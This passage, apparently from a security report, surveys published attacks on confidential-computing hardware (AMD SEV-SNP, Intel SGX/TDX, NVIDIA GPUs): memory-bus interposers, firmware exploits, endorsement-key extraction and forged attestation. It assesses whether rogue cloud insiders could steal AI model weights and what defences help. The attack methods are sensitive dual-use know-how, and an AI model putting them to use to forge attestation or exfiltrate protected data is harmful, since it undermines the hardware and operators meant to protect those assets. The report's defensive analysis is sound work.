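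AMD chose to fix BadRAM. The server manufacturer MiTAC Computing lists AMD's notice of 9 December 2024 together with the firmware versions that contain the fix. Shen and Qin give a likely reason for this exception to AMD's usual policy: attackers can sometimes carry out attacks on the memory system through software alone, which puts those attacks back inside the threat model.

Battering RAM, published in September 2025, defeats the type of start-up check that detects a falsified module. Its interposer leaves the memory looking normal during start-up, then creates the duplicate addresses. The parts cost less than $50. According to Creative Collaboration's *Intel and AMD trusted enclaves, the backbone of network security* (2025), the attack can read and alter encrypted data on both SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX, but only on servers that use DDR4 memory, the generation before the current DDR5. AMD's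 bulletin of 30 September on the attack offers no mitigation.

WireTap, disclosed at about the same time, is a passive attack on SGX servers with DDR4 memory. It steals the keys that the servers use to sign attestation reports (eSecurity Planet, *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*). The Hacker News (2025) puts the cost at about $1,000, including a logic analyser, which records electrical signals. The researchers described how a thief could use the keys against blockchain services such as Phala Network and Secret Network, to reveal confidential transactions or collect rewards without earning them. Intel again answered that an attacker with direct access to the hardware was out of scope.

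According to Intel, both interposer attacks of September 2025 were specific to its third-generation Xeon server processors with DDR4 memory. A few weeks later, TEE.fail showed that such attacks were also possible on newer servers with DDR5 memory, which is faster and harder to record.

### TEE.fail and Intel's certification key

Chuang, Seto and colleagues published TEE.fail in October 2025 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. They recorded a server's memory traffic for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They used simple soldering tools and second-hand equipment, including an outdated logic analyser not designed for this purpose. Goodin reports that one version of the apparatus fits into a 17-inch briefcase.

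Besides installing the device, the attacker has to control the server's operating system to steer the protected program while recording. A technician without a password can't do this alone, and neither can a remote administrator, but the two together can, as can an operator who does both jobs. The attacker can remove the device after obtaining the key. Goodin says the attack takes three minutes.

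The researchers extracted a fifth-generation Xeon's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which certifies the keys that sign Intel's attestation reports. They believe this was the first complete extraction of an attestation key from a TDX machine with Intel's fully trusted status, "UpToDate". The owner had installed every update, and a customer following all of Intel's advice would have accepted the machine.

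The researchers used the PCK to certify signing keys they had made themselves, then signed false SGX and TDX reports with those keys. The forged reports don't depend on any Intel protection, and Goodin notes that a computer with another company's processor could present one. The 2021 glitch study made similar forgeries possible on AMD chips, but the researchers who forged the Intel reports didn't have to disturb the chip's start-up or alter its firmware.

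The researchers tested the consequences on copies of real services, kept separate from the live networks. One of the services was BuilderNet, whose members use TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain without seeing each other's orders. With a stolen key, a dishonest operator could join, read configuration secrets and trade ahead of other people's transactions without detection. BuilderNet handles millions of dollars a month. Goodin reported in October 2025 that, according to the researchers, BuilderNet had not yet introduced any mitigation.

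Another test did not use the stolen certification key. Secret Network, which runs confidential programs on a blockchain, shares one master key among its servers and keeps it inside SGX enclaves. The researchers used the interposer to extract a private key from an enclave, then used it to obtain the master key. Even perfect protection of the attestation key would not have prevented this, because the same weakness in the memory encryption exposes both the signing keys and the secrets that customers put inside enclaves.

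### A GPU report from another computer

The researchers then attacked NVIDIA's confidential computing by presenting the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own. They did not extract a key from an NVIDIA chip or break its encryption. According to Goodin, the attack works because the GPU's report isn't tied to the virtual machine that the GPU serves. A customer has to rely on the main processor's report to connect the two, and the researchers could forge that report.

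The researchers demonstrated this with dstack, Phala Network's software for running packaged applications inside TDX. Two applications, one that hosts programming notebooks and one that provides a chat interface to a language model, passed NVIDIA's check while running without TEE protection. The researchers explain on their website that an attacker doesn't need to own a GPU. Goodin lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as the affected products.

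NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, in addition to protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs from this type of attack. This is sound advice for a data centre, but a customer who relies on attestation is checking remotely and cannot tell from the forged report that the physical controls are missing. The GPU's protection remained intact during the attack, but that GPU was in a machine the customer wasn't using.

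### TEE.fail on AMD's Zen 5

The AMD result is narrower. Chuang and colleagues tested an EPYC server with the Zen 5 design and its new Ciphertext Hiding feature. They ran OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a confidential virtual machine and recovered the private key it used to sign data. OpenSSL's programmers had written the signing code to take the same time whatever the key, which protects against an attacker who measures timing but not against one who recognises repeated ciphertext.

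This key belonged to an application. The researchers did not extract AMD's endorsement key, the VCEK, and could not forge AMD attestation reports with what they had found. The probable reason is that AMD's secure processor signs reports itself and has its own memory inside the chip, where an interposer cannot reach it. Intel's certification key is instead used by a protected program whose data pass through the server's ordinary memory.

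However, both makes of server keep the customer's secrets in ordinary memory. The experiment shows that an attacker can extract a valuable key from a genuine, up-to-date AMD machine whose attestation report is accurate. The researchers didn't try to read large amounts of arbitrary data this way. Recognising repetitions works well on a short key that a program uses predictably, but the experiment provides little evidence of how well it would work on anything else.

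SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that Intel and AMD both issued advisories and placed the attack outside their threat models. According to Intel, its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors are affected.

### The Milan root secret, obtained through software

The exclusion of physical attacks is harder to accept because the protection can also fail without one. In May 2026 Shen and Qin reported an attack that extracted the VCEK root secret from an EPYC 7413, a third-generation (Milan) AMD processor, without opening the server or attaching anything to it.

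Their attacker controls the host's software and can replace the firmware stored on the motherboard. An administrator can often do that over the network, as the researchers did, through the small management computer built into most servers. AMD's threat model covers this attacker, since it treats both the hypervisor and the start-up firmware as hostile.

The attack has two stages. The first, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's own code on the secure processor by exploiting a flaw in the chip's permanent start-up program. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 without technical details, and nobody had publicly shown that it could be exploited. The second stage, BadFuse, uses this code execution to obtain the root secret, which is stored in fuses. AMD had protected these fuses against reading but not properly against writing, and Shen and Qin found two independent ways to exploit the gap. Either one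 lets an attacker compute the chip's endorsement keys for every firmware version.

AMD responded to the two stages separately. Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it confidential until 12 May. On that day AMD published *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), which describes a "legacy attack" that firmware from 2021 onwards prevents. Shen and Qin reported BadFuse on 8 April. Three weeks later AMD passed on an internal expert's view that no action was necessary, since BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed.

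The 2021 firmware fix protects a provider that wants to keep its own server secure, but it doesn't stop an attacker who deliberately runs old firmware on a server they control. The chip's permanent start-up program doesn't block a return to old firmware, so an attacker who needs a version from before the fix can reinstall it. AMD's remedy was to make a chip running the old version sign with an old key, which a careful verifier rejects. BadFuse removes that safeguard, because an attacker with the root secret can sign as the newest version, and the signature no longer reveals that the firmware is old.

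Shen and Qin claim the result only for Milan. For future chips, they propose write-protecting the fuses or, as in the 2021 glitch study, making keys depend on the firmware's contents. With the second approach, AMD would lose a convenience, because a provider could no longer go back to an older version's key during an update.

### Fabricked and BREAKFAST

Fabricked also needs no physical access, and it works on much newer hardware. A modern AMD server processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network called Infinity Fabric. The motherboard's start-up firmware sets part of that network's configuration. AMD doesn't trust this firmware, so the secure processor has to check the result. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found in *FABRICKED* that the check was incomplete.

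The altered firmware misdirected some of the secure processor's writes while SEV-SNP was starting. Those writes should have set up the reverse map table, which records who owns each page of memory. The table was never set up correctly, but the server still reported that SEV-SNP had started normally. The hypervisor could then read and write anywhere in a victim's memory.

The researchers used the attack on Zen 5 to switch on debugging for a virtual machine after it had passed attestation, and to forge reports so that an altered machine passed as an approved one. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* notes that the attack succeeded every time and required no code inside the victim's machine. An administrator who could change both the hypervisor and the start-up firmware had all the access the attack required.

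AMD learned of the attack in August 2025 and shipped repaired firmware for its main server lines between 26 November and 15 December, months before the details became public. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists updates for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which use Zen 3 to Zen 5, although the researchers had confirmed the attack only on Zen 5. AMD rated the flaw 5.9 out of 10, on the basis that it compromised integrity but not confidentiality. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' demonstration, in which the hypervisor became able to decrypt a customer's memory.

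Fabricked did not involve extracting a signing key, so AMD's versioned keys can work as intended here. For each repaired series, AMD lists the minimum firmware version that a customer should require in an attestation report.

The same group soon broke SEV-SNP through Infinity Fabric again. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) used the hypervisor to make the secure processor change settings that the hypervisor was not allowed to change itself. On Zen 4 and Zen 5, they forged attestation and enabled debugging on victims' machines within 25 milliseconds and without a failure.

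AMD (2026) published firmware mitigations in May for the two flaws behind BREAKFAST. It gave one of them a score of 8.5 and warned that an attacker might be able to run code on the secure processor. Giersfeld and colleagues see Fabricked and BREAKFAST as cases of one systemic weakness, in which an untrusted hypervisor can reconfigure the network that the chip's protections rely on. They offer fixes for the individual flaws as a stopgap and argue for deeper changes to the architecture. More attacks of this type, and more updates, are therefore likely.

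### What an update can and cannot repair

An update works when the fault lies in replaceable firmware and the attacker hasn't obtained a lasting secret. BadRAM, Fabricked and BREAKFAST meet both conditions. The provider still has to install the new firmware, and the customer has to reject reports from older versions.

No update will stop the memory encryption in existing servers from producing repeated ciphertext, because the cipher is built into the processor's circuits. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it could not change the encryption engine through microcode. *TEE Anchor* reaches the same conclusion about Battering RAM and TEE.fail, and describes waiting for better hardware as unrealistic as of 2026. A new security version would give an Intel machine a new PCK, but an attacker with access to the server could extract that one in the same way. Programmers can disguise some of their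 own data in memory, which reduces the leak but does not eliminate it.

Nor can an update repair the leak of a Milan chip's root secret, since all the chip's later keys follow from it.

AMD's decisions about scope don't follow this division. In August 2026 it declared a physical attack on the secure processor out of scope, though it had already released updated firmware as an extra defence against the attack. It took no action on BadFuse, which needs no physical access. "Out of scope" means that the vendor hasn't promised to defend against an attack, so a customer has to find out separately whether a fix exists.

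| Attack | Hardware | Access and equipment | What the attacker obtained | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD servers with SEV-SNP | An altered memory module; in some cases software alone | Access to protected memory | AMD issued firmware fixes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | AMD SEV-SNP and Intel SGX with DDR4 | Interposer costing under $50 | Ability to read and alter protected data | Out of scope; AMD planned no fix |
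| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Interposer and logic analyser, about $1,000 | SGX attestation keys | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail on Intel (2025) | Fifth-generation Xeon with DDR5 | Interposer setup under $1,000, plus control of the operating system | PCK of a fully updated machine | Out of scope; microcode can't repair it |
| TEE.fail on NVIDIA (2025) | GPUs with confidential computing | Forged Intel report and another computer's GPU attestation | Acceptance of unprotected work as protected | NVIDIA pointed to physical controls |
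| TEE.fail on AMD (2025) | Zen 5 EPYC with DDR5 | Interposer setup under $1,000 | An application's signing key | Out of scope; no fix planned |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | EPYC 7413 (Zen 3) | Control of the host's software and firmware; no opened server | VCEK root secret | AMD mitigated the first stage in 2021 and took no action on the second |
| Fabricked (2026) | Zen 5 EPYC; AMD also updated Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware; no opened server | Protected memory and forged reports | Firmware updates from November 2025 |
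| BREAKFAST (2026) | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Control of the hypervisor; no opened server | Forged attestation and debugging access | Firmware mitigations, announced in May 2026 |

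## Does the protection hold against a rogue administrator?

Researchers have extracted endorsement keys, forged attestation reports and read protected memory, but these studies did not try to steal the weights of a frontier model. What they mean for a cloud administrator who wants such weights is an inference from several separate findings. The inference has four premises:

1. The KMS sends the key to the weights to whoever presents a valid attestation report with the approved measurement.
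2. A valid report proves only that the signer held a key certified by the chip maker.
3. Researchers have taken such keys out of genuine chips.
4. Some insiders could hold such a key and be in a position to use it.

If all four premises are true, attested key release does not by itself show that the weights stay in protected memory, because the owner would see the same successful check if the key went to an ordinary computer with a forged report. The first three are enough to make a report unreliable evidence, and the fourth connects the problem to the provider's staff. The argument doesn't show that anyone has stolen weights this way or that doing so would be easy.

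### Premise 1: a valid report is enough to get the key

The premise closely matches the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, but a real KMS may check more. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, advises verifiers to check the policy and the firmware version, and to confirm that the server has completed its start-up check for duplicate memory addresses. The newest report format also lists which vulnerability fixes were active when the virtual machine started and which are active now, so a verifier can tell a repaired machine from one that only runs newer firmware.

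These checks help when an intact chip reports accurately on a badly configured machine. They add little against a forgery, because whoever holds the signing key can choose every value in the signed document. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives an extreme example from the TEE.fail study. The researchers forged an Intel quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at Intel's highest trust level. A KMS that compares measurements would have rejected that quote, but a forger could copy the approved measurement when all parties can inspect the loader.

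A stronger objection is that the owner may also check facts outside the report. The owner may accept requests only from particular processors, for example, or keep the KMS offline except when it expects a server to load the model. Meta told Goodin that WhatsApp's SEV-SNP system has protections that would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but it did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD hardware. If an owner has such checks, the premise is false, and a stolen endorsement key is not enough to obtain the key that decrypts the weights.

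The problem may also be worse than the premise implies, because even a genuine report can be misleading. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the standard protocol for encrypted internet connections. A client could verify a legitimate server and still encrypt its data for a malicious machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast product.

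The reference design for model weights has a further safeguard: the KMS encrypts the weights' key with a public key authenticated by the attestation report. The Dresden finding concerns clients' connections to servers, so applying it to this design would be a guess.

### Premise 2: a valid report proves only that the signer held a certified key

Buhren and Krachenfels reached this conclusion in 2021. They added that owners who don't trust the remote party can't verify the integrity of their virtual machines, even though confidential computing is meant to make such trust unnecessary.

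An owner can reasonably infer from a valid signature that a machine is genuine if nobody is known to have extracted keys from that generation of processor. The safety of this inference therefore varies between processors.

An owner who serves a large model also receives an attestation from the GPU, signed with an NVIDIA key. On Intel servers, Chuang and colleagues passed the GPU check without stealing such a key, by using a report from another computer's GPU. Both of their test applications used the same software package, so a KMS that keeps its own record of which GPU belongs to which server might still detect the mismatch.

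The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes a design that should avoid this problem. The key that decrypts the weights goes straight to the accelerator, which releases it to nothing else, so a forged report from the main processor would not let an attacker decrypt the weights. This is an inference from the design, which none of these studies tested. NVIDIA's current systems also rely on a TEE in the main processor.

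The provider's own records could add evidence too, because the provider knows which processors it bought and where it installed them. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes matching the processor's report with a second statement from a security chip that the provider has certified, to show that the machine belongs to a public cloud. This should expose a report from a processor in somebody's home. But the proposal assumes that the provider's data centre can be trusted, so it can't protect an owner from a dishonest provider. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) also calls for attestation to show that a machine is in a trusted data centre, and notes that providers had not yet implemented this.

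Shen and Qin point out that the VLEK, the endorsement key that a whole provider shares, reaches the chip over a channel secured by the VCEK and so inherits the same guarantees. On a chip whose root secret has leaked, an owner should therefore not treat the VLEK as independent evidence, even though its certificate names the provider.

### Premise 3: researchers have taken such keys out of genuine chips

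This premise has the best experimental support, but it applies only to particular processor generations. The published extractions cover AMD's Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 and some Intel Xeons.

As the premise is worded, the argument does not cover a KMS that accepts only newer AMD processors. But an attacker can also produce a false report without extracting a key, by making a genuine secure processor sign something untrue or by corrupting the protections that keep its reports accurate. Schlüter and colleagues' Fabricked attack did this on Zen 5, and the later BREAKFAST attack did it on Zen 4 and Zen 5.

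*Mior*, published in September 2026, describes another software-only attack through Infinity Fabric. SEV-SNP passed its start-up checks even though critical memory protections had never been set up. A malicious hypervisor could then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, or forge valid attestation reports. Intel's attestation reports can also be forged without stolen keys. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, did this on TDX with a device on the memory bus.

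The argument therefore applies to more hardware if its third premise is that researchers have produced false reports that verify as genuine. However, many of the flaws behind this broader premise can be repaired. An owner who enforces AMD's minimum firmware values can rule out Fabricked on an intact chip, but no update can repair a leaked root secret.

The two kinds of forgery also differ in where they work. An attack such as Fabricked needs a server whose software the attacker controls, whereas an extracted key can sign reports anywhere. The owner has to assume that some Zen 3 chips' keys may already be in circulation, and has to consider whether the current firmware on newer AMD processors contains another flaw of the same kind. The record is discouraging, as the website that hosts *Mior* lists four attacks in the series.

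### Premise 4: some insiders could hold such a key and use it

This premise has the least experimental support, because it concerns people's jobs and opportunities. The TEE.fail demonstrations targeted copies of blockchain services, many of which let anyone join from any location. The operator of such a server has physical access to the machine and can open it without anyone's permission. An administrator at a large cloud company has much less freedom to do this, so applying those results to a cloud requires a further inference.

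*Attestable Audit* (2026), a proposal for auditing proprietary software without disclosing it, recommends cloud providers as hosts, but only if they have no incentive to attack either side. Cloud companies keep their servers in tightly controlled buildings, often at undisclosed locations, which makes physical access difficult for anyone with an interest in cheating. Google, for instance, does not clearly meet the proposal's condition, because it hosts Claude while developing its own Gemini models.

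Guards don't stop an administrator who extracts a key from a processor at home, or one who uses a software attack such as Shen and Qin's. They matter most against attacks on the memory bus, but those attacks have become easier to carry out. De Meulemeester and colleagues built a compact device that can be installed within minutes and runs at the memory's normal speed. Earlier DDR5 devices needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

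Separating staff duties is a more effective obstacle. A forged report is useless to somebody who can't reach the KMS or the encrypted weights, and a provider can give different people access to each. This works well against one dishonest employee, less well against two who cooperate, and not at all if the provider's management directs them.

A rogue administrator also risks detection. A forged request would look valid in the KMS's log, but it might come at an unexpected time or match no server the owner had planned to start. The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack. That is only mildly reassuring, because a successful forgery leaves a normal-looking record and extracting a key from a privately owned chip leaves no trace at the provider.

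The four premises together support the conclusion for a KMS that relies on attestation alone and accepts processors with compromised keys or flawed firmware. The argument is weaker if the owner also checks where requests come from, limits which machines may make them and watches the logs. It is unknown how much weaker, because the studies did not include an attack on such a system for model weights.

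### When the report is accurate but the memory leaks

Even a perfect attestation check would leave some risk, because an attacker may read data from a genuine protected machine after it passes. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two attacks that can do this on AMD processors. Mior disables memory protection, while Skyfall leaves it in place and recovers data from inside the processor.

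*SKYFALL* exploits data that remain in the processor's cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. To save time, the processor predicts where an item is in the cache from a short tag calculated from the item's address. Different addresses can have the same tag, and privileged software on the host can use these matches to recover data it isn't allowed to access. The researchers extracted the state of an SEV-SNP virtual machine and other protected data this way, and AMD assigned the flaw a vulnerability number.

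The demonstrations are little guide to whether an insider could steal terabytes of weights, most of which sit in GPU memory during use. But the keys that protect those weights are only a few dozen bytes long, so even a slow leak from the main processor could expose the keys. This is an inference, since the demonstrations did not involve an AI service. Shen and Qin cite a more relevant 2025 study, CipherSteal, which used repeated ciphertext to recover the input data of neural networks running in TEEs but did not target the models themselves.

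### What each insider can still do

| Insider | What confidential computing stops | What published results undermine | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote administrator | Reading weights in memory with the hypervisor's ordinary powers | Software attacks on AMD processors read protected data, and several also forged reports | Taking a frontier model's weights from a GPU server with current firmware |
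| Technician | Reading the contents of memory modules removed from a server | Devices on the memory bus exposed keys or interfered with protected machines; a voltage glitch took over the secure processor | Doing this unnoticed in a large cloud's data centre |
| Chip-owning administrator | Decrypting an intact server's memory with an endorsement key alone | Extracted keys sign valid reports for affected AMD and Intel processors | Persuading a working KMS to release the key to frontier weights |
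| The provider itself | Quiet access through ordinary management tools | All of the attacks above, without the obstacles of guards or separated duties | Whether a provider has ever done this, or a government has compelled one to |
| Owner's staff who handle the weights or edit the KMS's rules | Nothing that their legitimate access already allows | No attack on the processor is necessary | How well the owner's approval rules and monitoring would stop them |

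Among insiders, the protection makes the most difference against the remote administrator. Before memory encryption, an administrator needed only the access that came with the job to read the weights. Now the administrator needs a flaw that the provider or the owner has failed to deal with. New flaws have appeared several times a year, so the benefit depends on how fast the provider updates its servers and whether the owner rejects old firmware.

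Technicians can access the hardware, but often not the software that an attack also requires. De Meulemeester and colleagues, for example, used interfaces through which the hypervisor moves protected memory.

An administrator who owns the chip is best placed to defeat attestation and least able to defeat memory encryption. A copied endorsement key helps the administrator only if someone relies on a false attestation report, so the attack's success depends on the model owner's other checks.

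Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain that SEV-SNP's threat model treats the company that runs the hypervisor as untrusted but assumes that the company that houses the hardware will not attack it physically. In today's clouds, both are usually the same provider. The owner of the weights therefore has to believe that a provider willing to abuse its control of the software would not also abuse its physical access to the hardware. There may be reasons to believe this, such as the larger number of employees who would have to take part in a physical attack, but none of them come from the processor.

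No processor feature stops the owner's staff. The hardware can check which program is requesting the key, but it can't check who wrote the KMS's rules or why someone changed them. Even if the KMS runs inside the TEE, somebody still has to approve the software that runs there, and a person who could approve a malicious loader would have much the same power as one who could change the rules.

### Weights in storage and weights in service

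A model in service depends on attestation, but an encrypted backup doesn't if its owner keeps the key, so the same failure can affect the two differently.

| Event | Stored weights, key kept off site | Weights in service |
|---|---|---|
| An endorsement key leaks | No direct effect | A forged report may obtain the weights' key |
| A server's memory protection fails | No direct effect | Weights or keys in memory may leak |
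| Somebody copies the encrypted file | The copy is unreadable while its key stays secret | The copy is unreadable while its key stays secret |
| The weights' key leaks | Every copy encrypted with that key can be opened | Every copy encrypted with that key can be opened |

In the last two cases, an insider who cannot read a backup today may still have a reason to copy it, in case the key leaks later. The copy loses its value only if the model becomes obsolete before the key leaks.

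Serving a model also increases the exposure of its weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in GPU memory, contrasts training, which tends to run on purpose-built clusters that the developer controls tightly, with serving, which uses the same weights for millions of requests across rented accelerators, shared data centres and distant regions. Every site that serves the model holds the same secret, so a failure at any one of them can expose all of it.

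Suppose each of 20 sites had an independent one per cent chance of losing the weights in a year. The chance that at least one would lose them is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Real sites are not independent, since one flaw in a widely used processor could affect many of them at once. Even so, an owner can't judge the overall risk from its best-protected host, because the weights could be lost at any of the others.

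Giving the backup its own key doesn't protect the model if a server leaks, because the thief already has the same weights from the server. Secure storage is therefore most valuable for models that no outside machine serves, including unreleased or withdrawn models.

### Broken, or merely harder to defeat?

Buhren and Krachenfels rejected SEV as a protection against rogue administrators on the AMD processors of 2021, and later work has given that conclusion wider support. Attackers in the newer studies used the hypervisor, the firmware or the memory bus, all of which a provider's staff may control. In their poster for TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues warn users that they "must ensure they trust their cloud". Customers who bought the technology to avoid having to trust their cloud can reasonably call the protection broken.

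The opposing view is based on a more modest goal than making attacks impossible. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, wants to reduce the operator's access until an attack is not "economically or logically viable". By this standard, confidential computing provides some protection against most of the provider's employees, who have neither an unrepaired flaw to exploit nor the equipment and skill to attack a chip. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead add that encryption takes away a privileged insider's technical ability to read memory, which background checks and access audits don't do.

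*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, nine months after TEE.fail became public, ranks confidential computing for important parts of AI systems fourth in importance. The ranking shows that security specialists still have confidence in the approach, but it does not show that today's processors can withstand an attack by the provider.

The consortium's economic standard is also a problem for model weights, because the equipment for the published physical attacks cost at most about $1,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. That price would not stop anyone who wanted such a model. The main obstacles are skill, access and the risk of being caught, which deter a resentful employee far more than an intelligence service that has recruited one.

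The more favourable view applies to a remote administrator who acts alone against a server with current firmware, while the harsher view applies to the provider itself and to anyone who combines physical access with control of the software. A developer can reasonably use confidential computing to reduce the number of provider employees it has to trust, but the published evidence doesn't justify placing its weights with a provider it doesn't trust at all.

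## Checks and safeguards that do not rest on the endorsement key alone

A KMS that releases the key to the weights to anyone with a valid attestation report depends on every accepted endorsement key staying inside its chip. Chip makers can make those keys harder to extract and less useful to a thief. Model owners can check which chip signed the report and where that chip is. Owners and providers can also limit access to the servers, the KMS and the unencrypted weights.

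### Making a chip resist a glitch

Modern smartcards commonly contain circuits that monitor the supply voltage. Buhren and Krachenfels suggest that server processors could use such circuits to detect a glitch and shut down. They consider one NVIDIA patent promising because it has separately powered parts of a chip monitor each other. Intel lists a fault detector, the Tunable Replica Circuit, among its security technologies. But any one circuit may miss some glitches that still cause errors. Moving the voltage regulator into the processor would not be enough either, because electromagnetic pulses can cause similar errors without contact.

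A chip maker can also write the permanent start-up program so that a single error is less likely to change its decision. The program can make each important check twice, keep a running count that exposes a skipped step, and represent "accept" and "reject" by numbers that differ in many bits. Buhren and Krachenfels favour this approach because it also works against errors that don't come from the power supply. The approach slows the program somewhat, and no existing model covers every fault.

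Such hardening would hinder some insiders much more than others. If an attacker also had to cause a second, independent error with the same probability to pass an added check, the average time for the 2021 glitch to succeed on the Zen 3 chip would rise from about 40 minutes to three weeks. A technician could hardly keep a customer's server restarting for that long, but an administrator attacking a processor at home could.

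The root secret stored in a chip's fuses also needs protection. After extracting this secret from a Milan chip through software, Shen and Qin proposed blocking all writes to those fuses once the chip leaves the factory and making the chip enforce error-checking codes on the secret, which would expose extensive tampering. These measures address one of their two extraction methods. For the other, they recommend removing support for customers' own root keys or changing how the chip derives its endorsement key.

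### Keys derived from the firmware's content

AMD's version-bound keys failed against the glitch because the start-up program relied on the version number in altered firmware. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, has published a different model, the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE). In a DICE-style design, the start-up program hashes the firmware it has loaded and combines the result with the chip's secret:

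key = KDF(chip secret, Hash(firmware))

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way calculation that produces keys. It produces key A for AMD's own firmware and key B for altered firmware, even if the altered firmware carries the same version number. The attacker can read key B but can't work out key A from it. AMD certifies only key A, so the KMS rejects a report signed with key B.

The design works only while the chip's secret stays inside the start-up program. An attacker who recovers the secret from the fuses can calculate key A directly, so a chip with DICE-style keys would still need write-protected fuses.

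DICE also makes updates harder. AMD can currently release several firmware builds under one version number that all produce the same VCEK. With DICE, even a change unrelated to security would produce a new key, which AMD would have to certify and verifiers would have to accept. Providers would also lose the option of signing with an older key during an update, because the new firmware never receives the values needed to compute it. Buhren and Krachenfels recommend the model on security grounds, but say nobody can fully judge its practicality without knowing what AMD's firmware requires.

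### Memory encryption that doesn't repeat itself

Securing the endorsement key does not protect a customer's data on the memory bus. Intel's discontinued enclaves for personal computers protected this data by mixing a changing counter into the encryption. Repeated values produced unrelated ciphertexts, and if an attacker put back an old ciphertext, it no longer matched the current count.

A check value protects less without a counter. Intel (2026) lists a cryptographic integrity mode for TDX, which can detect altered data. But someone can restore old ciphertext together with its old check value and still pass the check, and the mode doesn't stop an observer from recognising repeated ciphertext.

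Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory bus to remain viable for the foreseeable future, and they call for research into encryption that keeps the stronger protection and still suits servers. Of the changes to the chip, such encryption would protect the most against a provider that attacks its own servers.

| Change to the chip | Insiders it would hinder | Whom the owner still has to trust | Status |
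|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch detection | Technician, chip-owning administrator | Chip maker | Common in smartcards; Intel lists a detector |
| Hardened start-up code | Mainly the technician | Chip maker | Known techniques, but only new chips can receive them |
| Write-protected secrets | Remote and chip-owning administrators | Chip maker | Proposed after the Milan attack |
| DICE-style keys | Technician, chip-owning administrator | Chip maker | Published model; AMD's VCEK uses version numbers |
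| Varying encryption with replay detection | Technician, the provider itself | Chip maker | Discontinued on Intel's PC chips; absent from current server TEEs |

### A list of approved chips

Model owners can check which chip signed a report without waiting for new processors. AMD's certificate ties each VCEK to the identifier of one processor, and Intel's certificates contain a similar number, the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID). In *TEE Anchor*, the organisation that manages the machines signs a certificate for each chip's identifier. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then checks that the organisation has certified the same chip.

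The proposal uses the chip's identifier because endorsement keys change with security updates. An organisation can withdraw a chip's certificate without waiting for AMD or Intel. In prototype tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel's technologies.

Suppose a provider gives the model owner a list of four AMD processors, A to D, that it keeps in guarded racks. One of the provider's administrators has the endorsement key extracted from a fifth processor, X, which was bought privately. The administrator sends the KMS a forged report with the approved measurement, an acceptable firmware version and a fresh nonce.

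A policy that accepts any genuine chip accepts the forged report, since AMD has certified X's key and every field has the expected value. A policy that accepts only chips A to D also checks the chip identifier in AMD's certificate, and rejects the report because the identifier is X's. Writing A's identifier into the report doesn't help the administrator, who would also need A's key to sign it.

| Source of the attestation report | Policy: any genuine chip | Policy: only chips A to D |
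|---|---|---|
| Chip A, in its rack | Passes | Passes |
| Key extracted from X | Passes | Fails |
| Key extracted from B | Passes | Passes |
| Chip C, after the provider sells it and withdraws its entry | Passes | Fails |

A thief now needs a key from one of four particular processors, rather than from any processor of a vulnerable generation. Somebody could still have extracted B's key before the provider bought the chip, during a repair, or through software while it was in service. The list also does little against a remote administrator with a software attack that works on a listed server, because a false report from that server carries an approved identifier.

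Chip lists don't work with AMD's shared provider key, the VLEK, because an attacker with a copy of that key could put any listed identifier into a report. An owner who wants to enforce a chip list on AWS would therefore need a dedicated host, which signs with the VCEK.

### Proving that a chip is in a data centre

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, use the term Proof of Cloud for cryptographic proof that a protected machine runs on hardware in a known provider's facility. Google already offers a form of it for Intel's TDX. According to Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, a customer can take the PPID from Intel's certificate and look it up in a public registry of Google's hosts. The entry gives the host's zone and the date Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. Google also puts a hash of the virtual machine's project, zone and instance number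 into the attestation report, which stops anyone from substituting a report from another customer's machine.

Flashbots, a company that develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, has added Google's registry check to its verification library. It would prefer a system that any provider can adopt, such as Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements. The platform's owner or a fleet manager, rather than Intel, signs each endorsement, which states that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner.

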